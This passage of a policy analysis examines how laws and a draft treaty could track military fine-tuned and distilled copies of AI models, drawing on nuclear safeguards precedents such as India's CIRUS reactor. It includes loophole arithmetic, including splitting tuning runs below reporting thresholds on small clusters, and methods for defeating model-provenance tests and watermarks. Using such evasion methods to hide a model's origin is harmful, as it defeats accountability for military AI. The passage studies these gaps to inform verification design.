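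A supplier can also learn about use by asking, but asking carries a risk. Before the designation, an Anthropic executive asked a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. Michael nevertheless cited the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security threat. Other suppliers have seen what followed and may prefer not to ask similar questions.

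### What a supplier could tell a treaty body

A treaty body could still learn something useful by requiring developers to report their deliveries. Anthropic replaces its models instead of updating them, so each new version reaches the government as a separate delivery. Anthropic could report which model it delivered, when and to whom, and whether it had trained that version specially for the customer. If it makes Claude Gov by fine-tuning a commercial model, as seems likely, the report would also disclose a derivative. The reports would not need to cover what the models are for, so they would fit purpose-blind jurisdiction.

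But Anthropic could not report what happened inside the classified network, including what users asked, whether a contractor had added an adapter, how many copies existed or whether the Pentagon had deleted the old ones. Only the state could supply that information, whether or not it let inspectors onto the network. A rule that bound only developers would miss most undisclosed adaptation even if every developer obeyed it.

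The United States is also an unusually open case. Outsiders know about these deployments because companies advertised them, a supplier sued the government, and journalists obtained contracts under a freedom-of-information law. Even so, Claude Gov had been in use for about three months before Anthropic announced it. The public evidence on the PLA's isolated networks consists of procurement notices, and no supplier has described in open court what it delivered.

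## How laws and a draft treaty treat modified models

California, New York and the European Union have written rules that affect modified models, and researchers have proposed stricter ones. Most of these rules set thresholds for the amount of computation used in the modification. The thresholds range from about twenty times to tens of thousands of times what a modest military tuning run needs.

### California and New York

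California's legislature passed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It is still useful because it defined derivatives in detail. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

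- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

Three of these categories do not depend on computation. An unchanged copy on a ministry's server would have counted as a derivative, as would a copy built into a targeting tool.

Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and made whoever did the tuning its developer. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and for ensuring, as far as reasonably possible, that a derivative's actions could be traced back to it. The shutdown requirement would have covered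 only derivatives the developer controlled, which excluded copies of published weights that others had downloaded.

The clause on fine-tuned copies also has a cost condition that may be a drafting mistake. Read literally, it covers only tuning that costs more than $10 million, which buys about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at three dollars per chip-hour and 40 per cent of peak speed. The $900 tuning run described earlier, on a 70-billion-parameter model, would fall outside the clause, although the tuned copy might still count once someone combined it with other software.

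A larger gap was that the bill did not cover government developers. It defined a developer as a "person", and a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so an army that tuned a covered model on its own computers would have had no duties under the bill.

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, which also applies above 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as initial training. This prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by training in stages. It has little effect on a model already over the threshold, since the $900 tuning run would add about one part in 240,000 to the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report, and those with annual revenues over $500 million must also publish a framework for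 managing catastrophic risks, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so its main duties are not aimed at the Pentagon's use of a model.

As the legislature passed it in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered a student distilled from any model above 10²⁶ operations if producing the student cost more than $5 million in computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the June wording may not reflect what New York now requires. The June version would also have missed cheap students. Producing DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1 took about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's share, which would cost roughly $1,000 at the same chip price.

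### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under an explanatory recital, this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, where these are meant to improve a model before deployment. Pistillo and Villalobos think it is unclear whether every small round of fine-tuning counts. It is also unclear whether the recital covers tuning that a customer does after deployment, which is when most military adaptation would happen.

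The mention of synthetic data is somewhat relevant to distillation, because a teacher model's answers are synthetic data. The student model's developer might have to count the computation used to generate those answers, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address distillation.

European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 explain when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider with its own legal duties. Under the indicative test, this happens if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the larger Llama 3, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on five trillion tokens. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose systemic risk (the AI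 Act's term for the most capable models) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would document its own training data but not the original developer's.

The test suits a regulator deciding which company should answer for a substantially new model. It was not designed to find military versions, and the Act would exclude most of them anyway. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". The exemption applies to private contractors as well as armed forces. A company that sells the underlying model on the European market still has duties under the Act for that model, but the Act does not cover the version on a defence ministry's network.

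European law counts training compute regardless of purpose but exempts military systems. A treaty that copied this exemption would lose the main benefit of covering systems regardless of purpose, because each state could remove a system from the treaty by calling it military.

### Counting tuning, distillation and expansion

Pistillo and Villalobos addressed many of their proposals to a 2023 US executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the proposals could apply to any compute threshold. The best known is the 15 per cent rule for fine-tuning, which applies whether a developer fine-tunes the model in one round or several.

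The derivation described earlier starts from a 2 per cent fall in prediction error because Pistillo and Villalobos chose to be about 95 per cent certain that an improvement was real. That level of certainty requires a fall of two standard deviations, and they found that the standard deviation of the measured error was about 1 per cent in data from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how language models improve with scale.

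The rule would miss narrow military tuning because prediction error here is an average over general text. Suppose a navy tunes a model until its error on sonar reports falls by half, and sonar reports make up 0.1 per cent of the test text. If the error before tuning was about the same on all kinds of text, the average falls by only 0.05 per cent, a fortieth of the improvement that the rule is designed to detect. The average might even rise, since narrow tuning can make a model worse at other things.

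Pistillo and Villalobos intended to exempt small tuning runs. They reason that 15 per cent of a $100 million training run is $15 million, which only large organisations can afford, so the rule would not affect individuals and research centres. It would also exempt most military tuning, because armed forces seldom need to spend $15 million on it, though they could afford to. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 15 per cent tuning run takes a model over the threshold only if the original training used between 8.7 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

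For distillation they suggest either giving a student its teacher's status, under the inherited-status rule discussed earlier, or lowering the threshold tenfold. Inherited status would cover what they call an "incognito" teacher, a large model that a developer trains, never releases and uses only to produce smaller ones. A defence laboratory could use an undeclared teacher in the same way, and the rule would then work only if the regulator knew the teacher existed. Lowering the threshold doesn't require anyone to identify the teacher, but the tenfold figure simplifies widely varying results. In one experiment they cite, distillation matched ordinary training with 2.5 times less computation, and in another, a student of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took 50 times less.

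They also consider model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the larger result. The studies they cite report savings of 20 to 76 per cent compared with training a model of that size from scratch. They suggest halving the threshold for expanded models or, to be cautious, lowering it to a fifth of its usual level. Their rule for inference has the practical difficulties described earlier.

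### What the draft treaty counts as training

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set compute thresholds, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a numerical limit on training after pre-training. A proposal by Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities.

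Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They define post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training. Further training of a model that existed before the treaty also counts as post-training, and a parallel treaty text published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains the same rule. A defence ministry or university therefore could not avoid the limit by calling its tuning something else.

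The draft bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training runs in general. Runs above 10²² FLOP that remain below the bans need reporting and approval, and smaller runs need neither. For an existing 70-billion-parameter model such as the larger Llama 3, the limits compare with the other rules as follows. (That model is too small for SB 1047 to have covered it, so the first row only illustrates the scale.)

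| Rule | Effect of crossing the line | Tuning compute | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The tuned version becomes a new covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 71 trillion |
| European Commission's 2025 test | The modifier becomes a provider | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 trillion |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | The tuning counts towards the model's total | 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.25 trillion |
| Draft treaty, ban | The run is illegal | 10²³ FLOP | 238 billion |
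| Draft treaty, reporting | The run needs approval | 10²² FLOP | 24 billion |

The tuning run that cost $900 used one billion tokens. It is 24 times too small for the strictest line in the table.

The ban would still stop a good deal of commercial work. Meta's main fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, at 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been illegal, and so would reinforcement learning on the scale that xAI described for Grok 4. The Allen Institute's later tuning of the same Llama model, at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would have needed no report. The limit is meant to prevent large gains in general ability, which the drafters fear, and it does not restrict small specialised changes.

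The draft also lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so the drafters think it is infeasible to stop people from using them, though feasible to prevent large modifications. An army could therefore keep running any model it already had, and the draft's training rules would not require it to list its copies.

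The draft's definitions do not treat distillation separately. Training a student model on a teacher's answers is a training run, but generating those answers is not. DeepSeek's training of its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student would count as post-training far below the reporting threshold, and the student would not take on any status R1 has under the draft. Merging two models by averaging their weights takes very little computation and arguably optimises nothing, so it may not be a training run either.

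The rules become much more intrusive once a run exceeds 10²² FLOP. The state must submit all the training code and data before the run begins. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training. Scher and colleagues expect some of the data to be classified and propose logging access to it and protecting it against copying. Even so, the Pentagon would have to show a Chinese inspector what it was teaching a model, and the PLA would have to show an American one. Both would have a strong reason to keep their tuning below 10²² FLOP, and little military tuning would need more.

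The drafters defend the 10²² FLOP line partly by observing that models trained on that scale have so far appeared innocuous. That is reasonable for a model trained from scratch, but it is weaker evidence about using the same amount of compute to train a finished frontier model further, because that model starts with everything it learned in a training run thousands of times larger. The drafters warn of a related danger, that a future method making much better use of fine-tuning would threaten the agreement. They would restrict research into such methods but permit and encourage research on specific applications that does not advance general ability.

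The post-training limit also applies to each run. The articles that define and apply it contain no rule on whether inspectors should add up successive runs on the same model. Without one, a ministry could tune a model with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP every month and never report it. The 15 per cent rule handles this better because it counts all tuning together.

### What sixteen chips can do

The draft requires states to keep any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Smaller clusters may stay outside. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. With each chip running at 40 per cent of its peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a month's work comes to:

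16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) = 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

The one-billion-token tuning run used 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen chips could complete it about 39 times in 30 days without breaking the treaty, as long as each run was separate. An armed force could use those runs to make a version for each of its intelligence desks, or to try many sets of training data and keep the best result. A single run would cross the reporting threshold only if it lasted more than about 18 days at this speed.

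Scher and colleagues make the more optimistic assumptions that chips run at 50 per cent of peak and use less precise arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. They calculate that sixteen H100s would then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. They take the second figure as evidence that hidden small clusters are impractical for prohibited training. They do not give a time for 10²³ FLOP, the post-training limit at which the draft bans further tuning. On the same assumptions, a state willing to cheat could reach it in 73 days with equipment that costs about $500,000.

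Memory would limit the cluster more than speed would. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to fully fine-tune a model with about 80 billion parameters, so a ministry with a much larger model would have to use LoRA or more chips. Many useful models fit within that limit, including the "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory wanted to run on sixteen H100s.

A lower limit would be hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can mostly identify facilities with 10,000 H100s, but that a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features. Scher and colleagues also expect the search to become difficult below about 100 chips. Their treaty articles give states 120 days to declare every cluster of more than sixteen chips, but in their timetable for finding clusters, they don't expect the smallest to be registered until the second year. They mention eight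 H100s as a possible lower limit. At 40 per cent of peak, eight H100s would be fast enough to finish the one-billion-token run in about a day and a half, but they would need LoRA to fit it in memory.

The draft treaty forbids states to avoid monitoring by splitting up a cluster, networking small clusters together or moving chips between sites. These rules protect the limits on large training runs. They would not stop a ministry from buying sixteen chips for one office and tuning models there, because the tuning is legal.

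### Where purpose comes back in

The draft treaty's limits mostly apply regardless of purpose. Any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the developer's intent. A ministry that used 2 × 10²³ FLOP to tune a model could not defend itself by showing that the model was used to plan supply convoys.

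The draft treaty's exceptions depend on a model's purpose. The technical body may allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China. A state might therefore present a military vision system as one for self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues also suggest that reviewers check training data for signs that a developer is training a model for especially dangerous tasks. Their example is automating AI research, but reviewers would also see any military content in the data.

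An appendix describes a hypothetical path to the treaty in which the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on "high-consequence AI systems", including each system's purpose and capabilities but not its weights or algorithms. This is the only part of the proposal that might require a state to tell another what a military model was for. It relies on each state to describe its own systems accurately, and the proposal does not define "high-consequence".

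The draft treaty's main provision for armed forces is the lighter inspection of sensitive sites described earlier. Scher and colleagues admit that other states might find this unfair. The draft has no separate rules for military fine-tuning, so the same compute limits apply to a defence ministry and a hospital.

To find out about small military derivatives, a treaty body would need a rule that did not depend on the amount of tuning. Miotti and colleagues' capability test could catch some of them, but somebody would have to choose the tests. A general test would miss the navy's sonar model for the same reason the 15 per cent rule does, and a test on sonar reports would mean looking for a military use.

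SB 1047's definition comes closer to what such a body would need because it is based on descent from a covered model. It counted a copy as a derivative whether or not anyone had changed it, and inspectors could apply that part without asking about the copy's purpose. To use the definition in a treaty, negotiators would have to extend it to governments, remove the $10 million condition and add student models. They would also have to decide which of the many thousands of civilian copies and variants states could leave out of their reports. The rule would still rely on each state to declare the copies on its own military networks.

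## Nuclear safeguards on derived material and supplier consent

Nuclear suppliers have faced the problem of derived material since the 1950s. A reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which the owner can chemically separate from the spent fuel (reprocessing) and use in new fuel or a weapon. A rule that covered only the uranium a supplier had shipped would miss this plutonium, just as a rule that covers only a declared model misses its tuned copies. Governments therefore wrote rules that still apply after the material changes. India's 1974 nuclear test exposed the weakness of the early rules.

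### Safeguards on produced material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material. Its older agreements follow INFCIRC/66, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968). Each agreement covers particular items, such as one reactor or one shipment of fuel, and safeguards extend to what a state makes with them. Plutonium from a safeguarded reactor therefore comes under safeguards even if the state mined the uranium itself, as does plutonium made from safeguarded fuel in a reactor the state built.

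A state may load a reactor of its own with a mixture of safeguarded and other fuel. INFCIRC/66 handles this with a ratio:

r = fissionable isotopes in safeguarded fuel / all fissionable isotopes in the reactor

If r, the safeguarded fraction of a reactor's fuel, is below 0.3, safeguards apply to the same fraction of the plutonium the reactor produces. For example, if 20 per cent of the fuel is safeguarded, 20 per cent of the plutonium is too. If r is 0.3 or above, safeguards apply to all the plutonium. Safeguards end if the state uses the material up, dilutes it beyond use or puts an equivalent amount of other material under safeguards in its place. Before the state sends material abroad, the IAEA must normally satisfy itself that safeguards will continue there.

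INFCIRC/66 binds a state only where an agreement adopts its terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 led to a much broader type of agreement for states without nuclear weapons. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, known as INFCIRC/153, safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, so inspectors do not need to prove which supplier or reactor a batch of plutonium came from. Purpose still matters, because a state may withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine fuel.

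### Consent rights in American law

Safeguards can reveal that a state has diverted material, but they do not let a supplier veto a step that the state describes as peaceful. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act gives the United States that power through the agreements it signs with buyers. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2025) explains that Congress added strict conditions in 1978.

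The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires a buyer to get American approval before it enriches or reprocesses supplied material, or material used in a supplied reactor or produced with supplied fuel. The buyer also needs consent to transfer any of this material to another country, and must promise not to use it for nuclear explosives "or for any other military purpose". Safeguards on the material last as long as the buyer controls it, even if the agreement ends. If a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied and of the plutonium made with it.

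All these conditions also apply to facilities that a buyer builds using transferred "sensitive nuclear technology", even if they contain no American material. The president can waive any of the requirements on national security grounds, although Kerr and Nikitin report that no agreement in force has used this general waiver. Congress passed a separate law to exempt India from some of the requirements.

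### India's CIRUS reactor

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. Under the terms summarised in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and the two governments would decide later who would supply the fuel. The United States sold India the heavy water, a rare form of water that the reactor needed to run.

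| Commitment | What India promised | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian reactor agreement, April 1956 | To use the reactor only for peaceful purposes | Safeguards |
| Canadian letter on fuel, February 1960 | To use Canadian fuel, and plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes | Independent inspection; any rule for plutonium from Indian fuel |
| American heavy-water contract, March 1960 | To use the water only in India, for peaceful atomic energy | In the clause on use, any mention of plutonium |

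The Canadian letter was secret, but a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed it to an American official, whose notes survive in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Under its terms, India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and check the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, and Canada conceded in the letter that this was impossible because nobody could tell which plutonium had come from Canadian fuel. As a substitute, India could offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a market price.

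The American official told Williamson that Canada had no safeguards. Williamson replied that the 1956 agreement had contained none, so Canada could not add them afterwards. Canada also feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone with Indian fuel, and that a failure would damage Canadian prestige. By the time Canada raised safeguards, it had invested too much in the project to withdraw.

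The governments then disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. In a September 1970 telegram, the State Department (1970) held that a peaceful nuclear explosive was indistinguishable from a weapon, so using CIRUS plutonium in one would break the heavy-water contract. The United States sent India a formal warning that November. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. A State Department assessment from February 1972 predicted that India would probably call a device peaceful and therefore consistent with its promises (National Security Archive, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, 2011).

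India tested a nuclear explosive on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS. Two hours later, the Indian foreign secretary told the American deputy chief of mission that the test was an experiment for purposes such as mining and earth-moving (Schneider, in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*). India had openly kept to its own interpretation of the contract. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), another cable sent that day, states that India did not accept the American reading, and Schneider found "no dissimulation" in what Indian officials had said about their plans.

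The American case was also weak because the United States had no records that could prove India had broken its arguable promise about American heavy water. In August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* still treated it as an open question whether that water had helped to make the plutonium in the device. India had produced some heavy water of its own since 1962 and, according to the Wisconsin Project, could use it as it pleased.

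Neither the six points in the Canadian letter nor the heavy-water clause that the State Department quoted required India to ask for the supplier's consent before taking the decisive step of separating plutonium from spent fuel.

### How suppliers changed the rules

After the test, seven supplier governments met in London and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). The IAEA published the group's first guidelines in 1978 as *Communication Received from Certain Member States*. Suppliers would sell listed items only if the buyer explicitly ruled out "any nuclear explosive device". This wording settled the argument over CIRUS because it covered nuclear explosives for any purpose, including digging canals.

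The guidelines also covered copied technology. If a supplier transferred an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, the buyer had to accept IAEA safeguards on any plant of the same type that it built and started up within an agreed period of at least 20 years. Suppliers would apply a "conclusive presumption" that the new plant used the transferred technology, so nobody had to prove copying. For plutonium, suppliers would only "endeavour" to include terms on reprocessing and storage in their contracts, whereas American law in the same year required consent for reprocessing.

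Such rules work only if all suppliers keep to them. When Canada cut off fuel and equipment after the test, the Soviet Union took its place, according to the National Security Archive. But the Soviet terms were tighter than the old ones. In September 1976 India told the IAEA that it would receive 200 tonnes of Soviet heavy water, and sought an agreement to put fissionable material made with it under safeguards.

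### Reprocessing in Japan and South Korea

Japan shows how consent rights work between allies. In August 1978 the US Department of Energy told Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, the first request of its kind under the new law. The United States approved it, and further approvals followed until 1988, when a revised agreement gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to send spent fuel to Europe. The United States also gave 30 years' consent for shipping the separated plutonium home by sea. Kerr and Nikitin describe the 1988 agreement as controversial, but Congress did not block it.

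South Korea has had less freedom, which shows that a consent right can still restrain a close ally decades after the first reactor sale. The South Korean president and President Trump agreed at a summit in October 2025 to widen the country's rights to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Formal talks to carry out the summit's agreements opened in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*), but by July they were moving much more slowly than expected (유, 2026, *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*).

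### Applying the rules to AI models

The same four steps, from supply to onward transfer, occur with AI models.

| Step | Nuclear rule | Equivalent rule for models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied weights | Buyer promises no military use and accepts safeguards | Buyer accepts conditions and inspection with the weights | Public weights reach people who have promised nothing to an inspector |
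| Tuned copies | Supplier approves enrichment and reprocessing | Supplier or treaty body approves tuning | Tuning can take hours on a few chips |
| Distilled students | Safeguards apply to plutonium made with supplied fuel | Student inherits its teacher's status | The student contains none of the teacher's weights |
| Onward transfer | Supplier approves each transfer abroad | Supplier approves each new holder | Sending a copy leaves the sender's own copy in place |

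Like the 1956 reactor agreement, Meta's old licence for Llama prohibited military use but gave the supplier no way to check whether users complied. Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon had the same weakness. In both of these AI cases, better wording would have achieved little without inspection.

Publishing weights creates a further problem because the supplier can no longer refuse consent to their use. The nuclear suppliers of 1978 avoided this problem by excluding from their rules on "technology" any data already available to the public or released internationally without restrictions. An equivalent exclusion for AI would release every derivative of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama from control. A treaty would instead have to put duties on the states that use such models.

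The 20-year presumption is more promising. A treaty could presume that any language model is a derivative if a state builds it within a fixed period after receiving a covered model's weights or buying its answers in bulk. Inspectors would not have to settle whether Alibaba learned from Claude. Twenty years would be far too long for AI, and even two would cover almost every model in a country with an active industry. The rule would then resemble INFCIRC/153, with inspectors keeping an inventory of all models regardless of origin.

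A treaty body could not review thousands of tuning runs one at a time, but it could approve a facility and a class of work for several years, as in the advance consent given to Japan. The ban on explosive devices is harder to copy. It applies regardless of purpose because an explosive device is a recognisable object, which a military model is not. The closest equivalent would be a ban on all undeclared tuning of covered models, whatever its purpose.

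### Where the analogy breaks down

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, within the limits of measurement error, and compare the result with what a reactor's operating history implies. If someone removes a kilogram, the store is a kilogram short. Model weights cannot be accounted for this way, because a ministry can copy a file and still show inspectors the original. An American demand for the return of supplied weights would therefore achieve little. Similarly, the Pentagon could return one copy of Claude, and nobody outside could confirm that it had kept no others.

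Attribution was imperfect for plutonium too. Inspectors can tie plutonium to a reactor, but at CIRUS they could not tie it to one country's fuel. INFCIRC/66 gets around this with a proportional calculation, which works because one gram of plutonium can substitute for another and a batch can be divided. Neither is true of a model. A proportional rule based on training data would make about 0.02 per cent of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 subject to the treaty, which is meaningless because nobody can inspect that fraction of its weights.

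AI developers also lose leverage faster than nuclear suppliers do. A reactor needs fuel, parts and expertise for decades, which gives its supplier repeated chances to insist on terms. A delivered model keeps working without its developer. The developer has some leverage over buyers who want the next version, but the Pentagon's move to other companies shows how quickly a large customer can find a substitute.

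### Testing whether one model derives from another

A fine-tuned copy does carry evidence of its origin. Before pre-training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers, and two models that start from different random numbers end up with their internal units in unrelated orders. Fine-tuning largely preserves the order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They measure how similar two models are, then shuffle the units of one and measure again, many times:

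p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar) / (1 + total number of shuffles)

If none of 99 shuffles matches the similarity of the original order, p is 0.01, so independent models would produce such a result at most one time in a hundred. The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models. A state could defeat this test by reordering the units itself, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The researchers therefore built a second test that compares how units respond to text. It withstood reordering and still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch.

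Inspectors may not get to see a ministry's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for derivatives that uses only models' outputs, checking whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in the PLA's procurement requests.

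Error rates like these matter more when derivatives are rare. Suppose a ministry runs 1,000 models, of which 40 are undeclared derivatives, and a test catches 85 per cent of derivatives but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models. The test would find 34 derivatives, miss 6 and wrongly flag about 10 other models. These results are good enough for deciding which weights to examine next, but too weak to support an accusation of cheating.

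A developer that kept its training records has a stronger test of whether another model was derived from its own. Models memorize text from late in training slightly more than text from early on, so how well a derivative has memorized the original training data correlates with the order in which the original model saw it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on over 40 fine-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was about one in 100 million or less. The method needs the original developer's cooperation, which a treaty could require for declared models.

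None of these tests would reliably expose a distilled student. Comparing weights should connect the PLA laboratory's "DeepSeek-70B" to Llama, but would reveal nothing about its teacher, R1. A teacher's developer can leave evidence in students by watermarking the teacher's answers, slightly favouring some words over others in a secret pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) detected the pattern in a student even when only 5 per cent of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. However, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu et al., 2025) showed that a student's developer can remove the inherited pattern and keep most of what the student learned.

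All these methods also require access to the suspect model, or at least to its answers. Inspectors could use them to help check a state's declaration that a model on its network is unrelated to a covered one, but not to find a model the state has never shown to anyone. A defence laboratory that distils its own country's model has no reason to watermark the answers.

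## Nuclear fuel withdrawn from safeguards for submarines

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets the terms on which a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives. In practice, states want the material as fuel for submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 is the closest precedent for letting a state declare an AI model and then use it for military work that the state does not have to describe.

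### What paragraph 14 requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to make nuclear explosives, but not to use nuclear material for other military purposes. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains that the committee negotiating INFCIRC/153 therefore had to provide for material that a state moved into a legal military activity. Committee members already worried that states could use withdrawals as a loophole for making bombs, according to *Safeguarding the Military Naval Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Philippe, 2014).

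The IAEA text sets four main conditions:

- **Notice.** The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
- **Undertaking.** The state promises not to use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosive devices while it is outside safeguards.
- **Arrangement.** The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state reports the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material and any exports of it. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.
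- **Secrecy.** The IAEA's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. It does not involve approving the military activity, having classified knowledge of it or deciding how the state uses the material in it.

The IAEA can therefore hold out for better reporting, but it cannot veto the submarine. It is unclear whether its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, could reject an arrangement. Philippe expected arrangements to go to the Board for approval, but the IAEA now promises only to send them there "for appropriate action".

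### Brazil, Australia and South Korea

No state has yet concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14, according to VCDNP's *Nuclear-Powered Submarines and Non-Proliferation*. Three states are seeking one or its equivalent.

| | Brazil | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the IAEA | December 2021 | September 2021 | Formal notice by September 2026 |
| Source or type of fuel | Made in Brazil, in plants under safeguards | Supplied by Britain and the United States inside submarines or welded power units | Uranium enriched to below 20 per cent |
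| Latest known position | Technical talks had accelerated by November 2025 | Talks continuing in September 2026 | Consultations at an early stage |

Brazil's version of the clause is Article 13 of an agreement it shares with Argentina. Article 13 replaces the "non-application" of safeguards with "special procedures", which apply only while the material is used for propulsion or to operate a vessel or prototype. Philippe takes this to mean that safeguards still cover the fuel during manufacture, storage and disposal. Paragraph 14 is less clear about where the military activity begins.

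According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Brazil, Brazil listed what it considered sensitive, and the IAEA proposed measures designed around that list to protect secrets. In September 2024 inspectors tested a procedure for checking the design of Brazil's land-based prototype reactor without learning protected details. A year later, Japan noted in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025) that the talks had sped up and design checks were taking place regularly.

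Australia plans to acquire its submarines through AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had issued four reports on the plan by November 2025, according to *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Australia lists the matters under negotiation, including what inspectors may verify before fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement lasts and when ordinary safeguards resume. Inspectors had already visited a naval base and the planned construction site and taken environmental samples. Under the AUKUS partners' agreement, in force since January 2025, no nuclear material can go to Australia until the arrangement exists, according to the Australian Mission.

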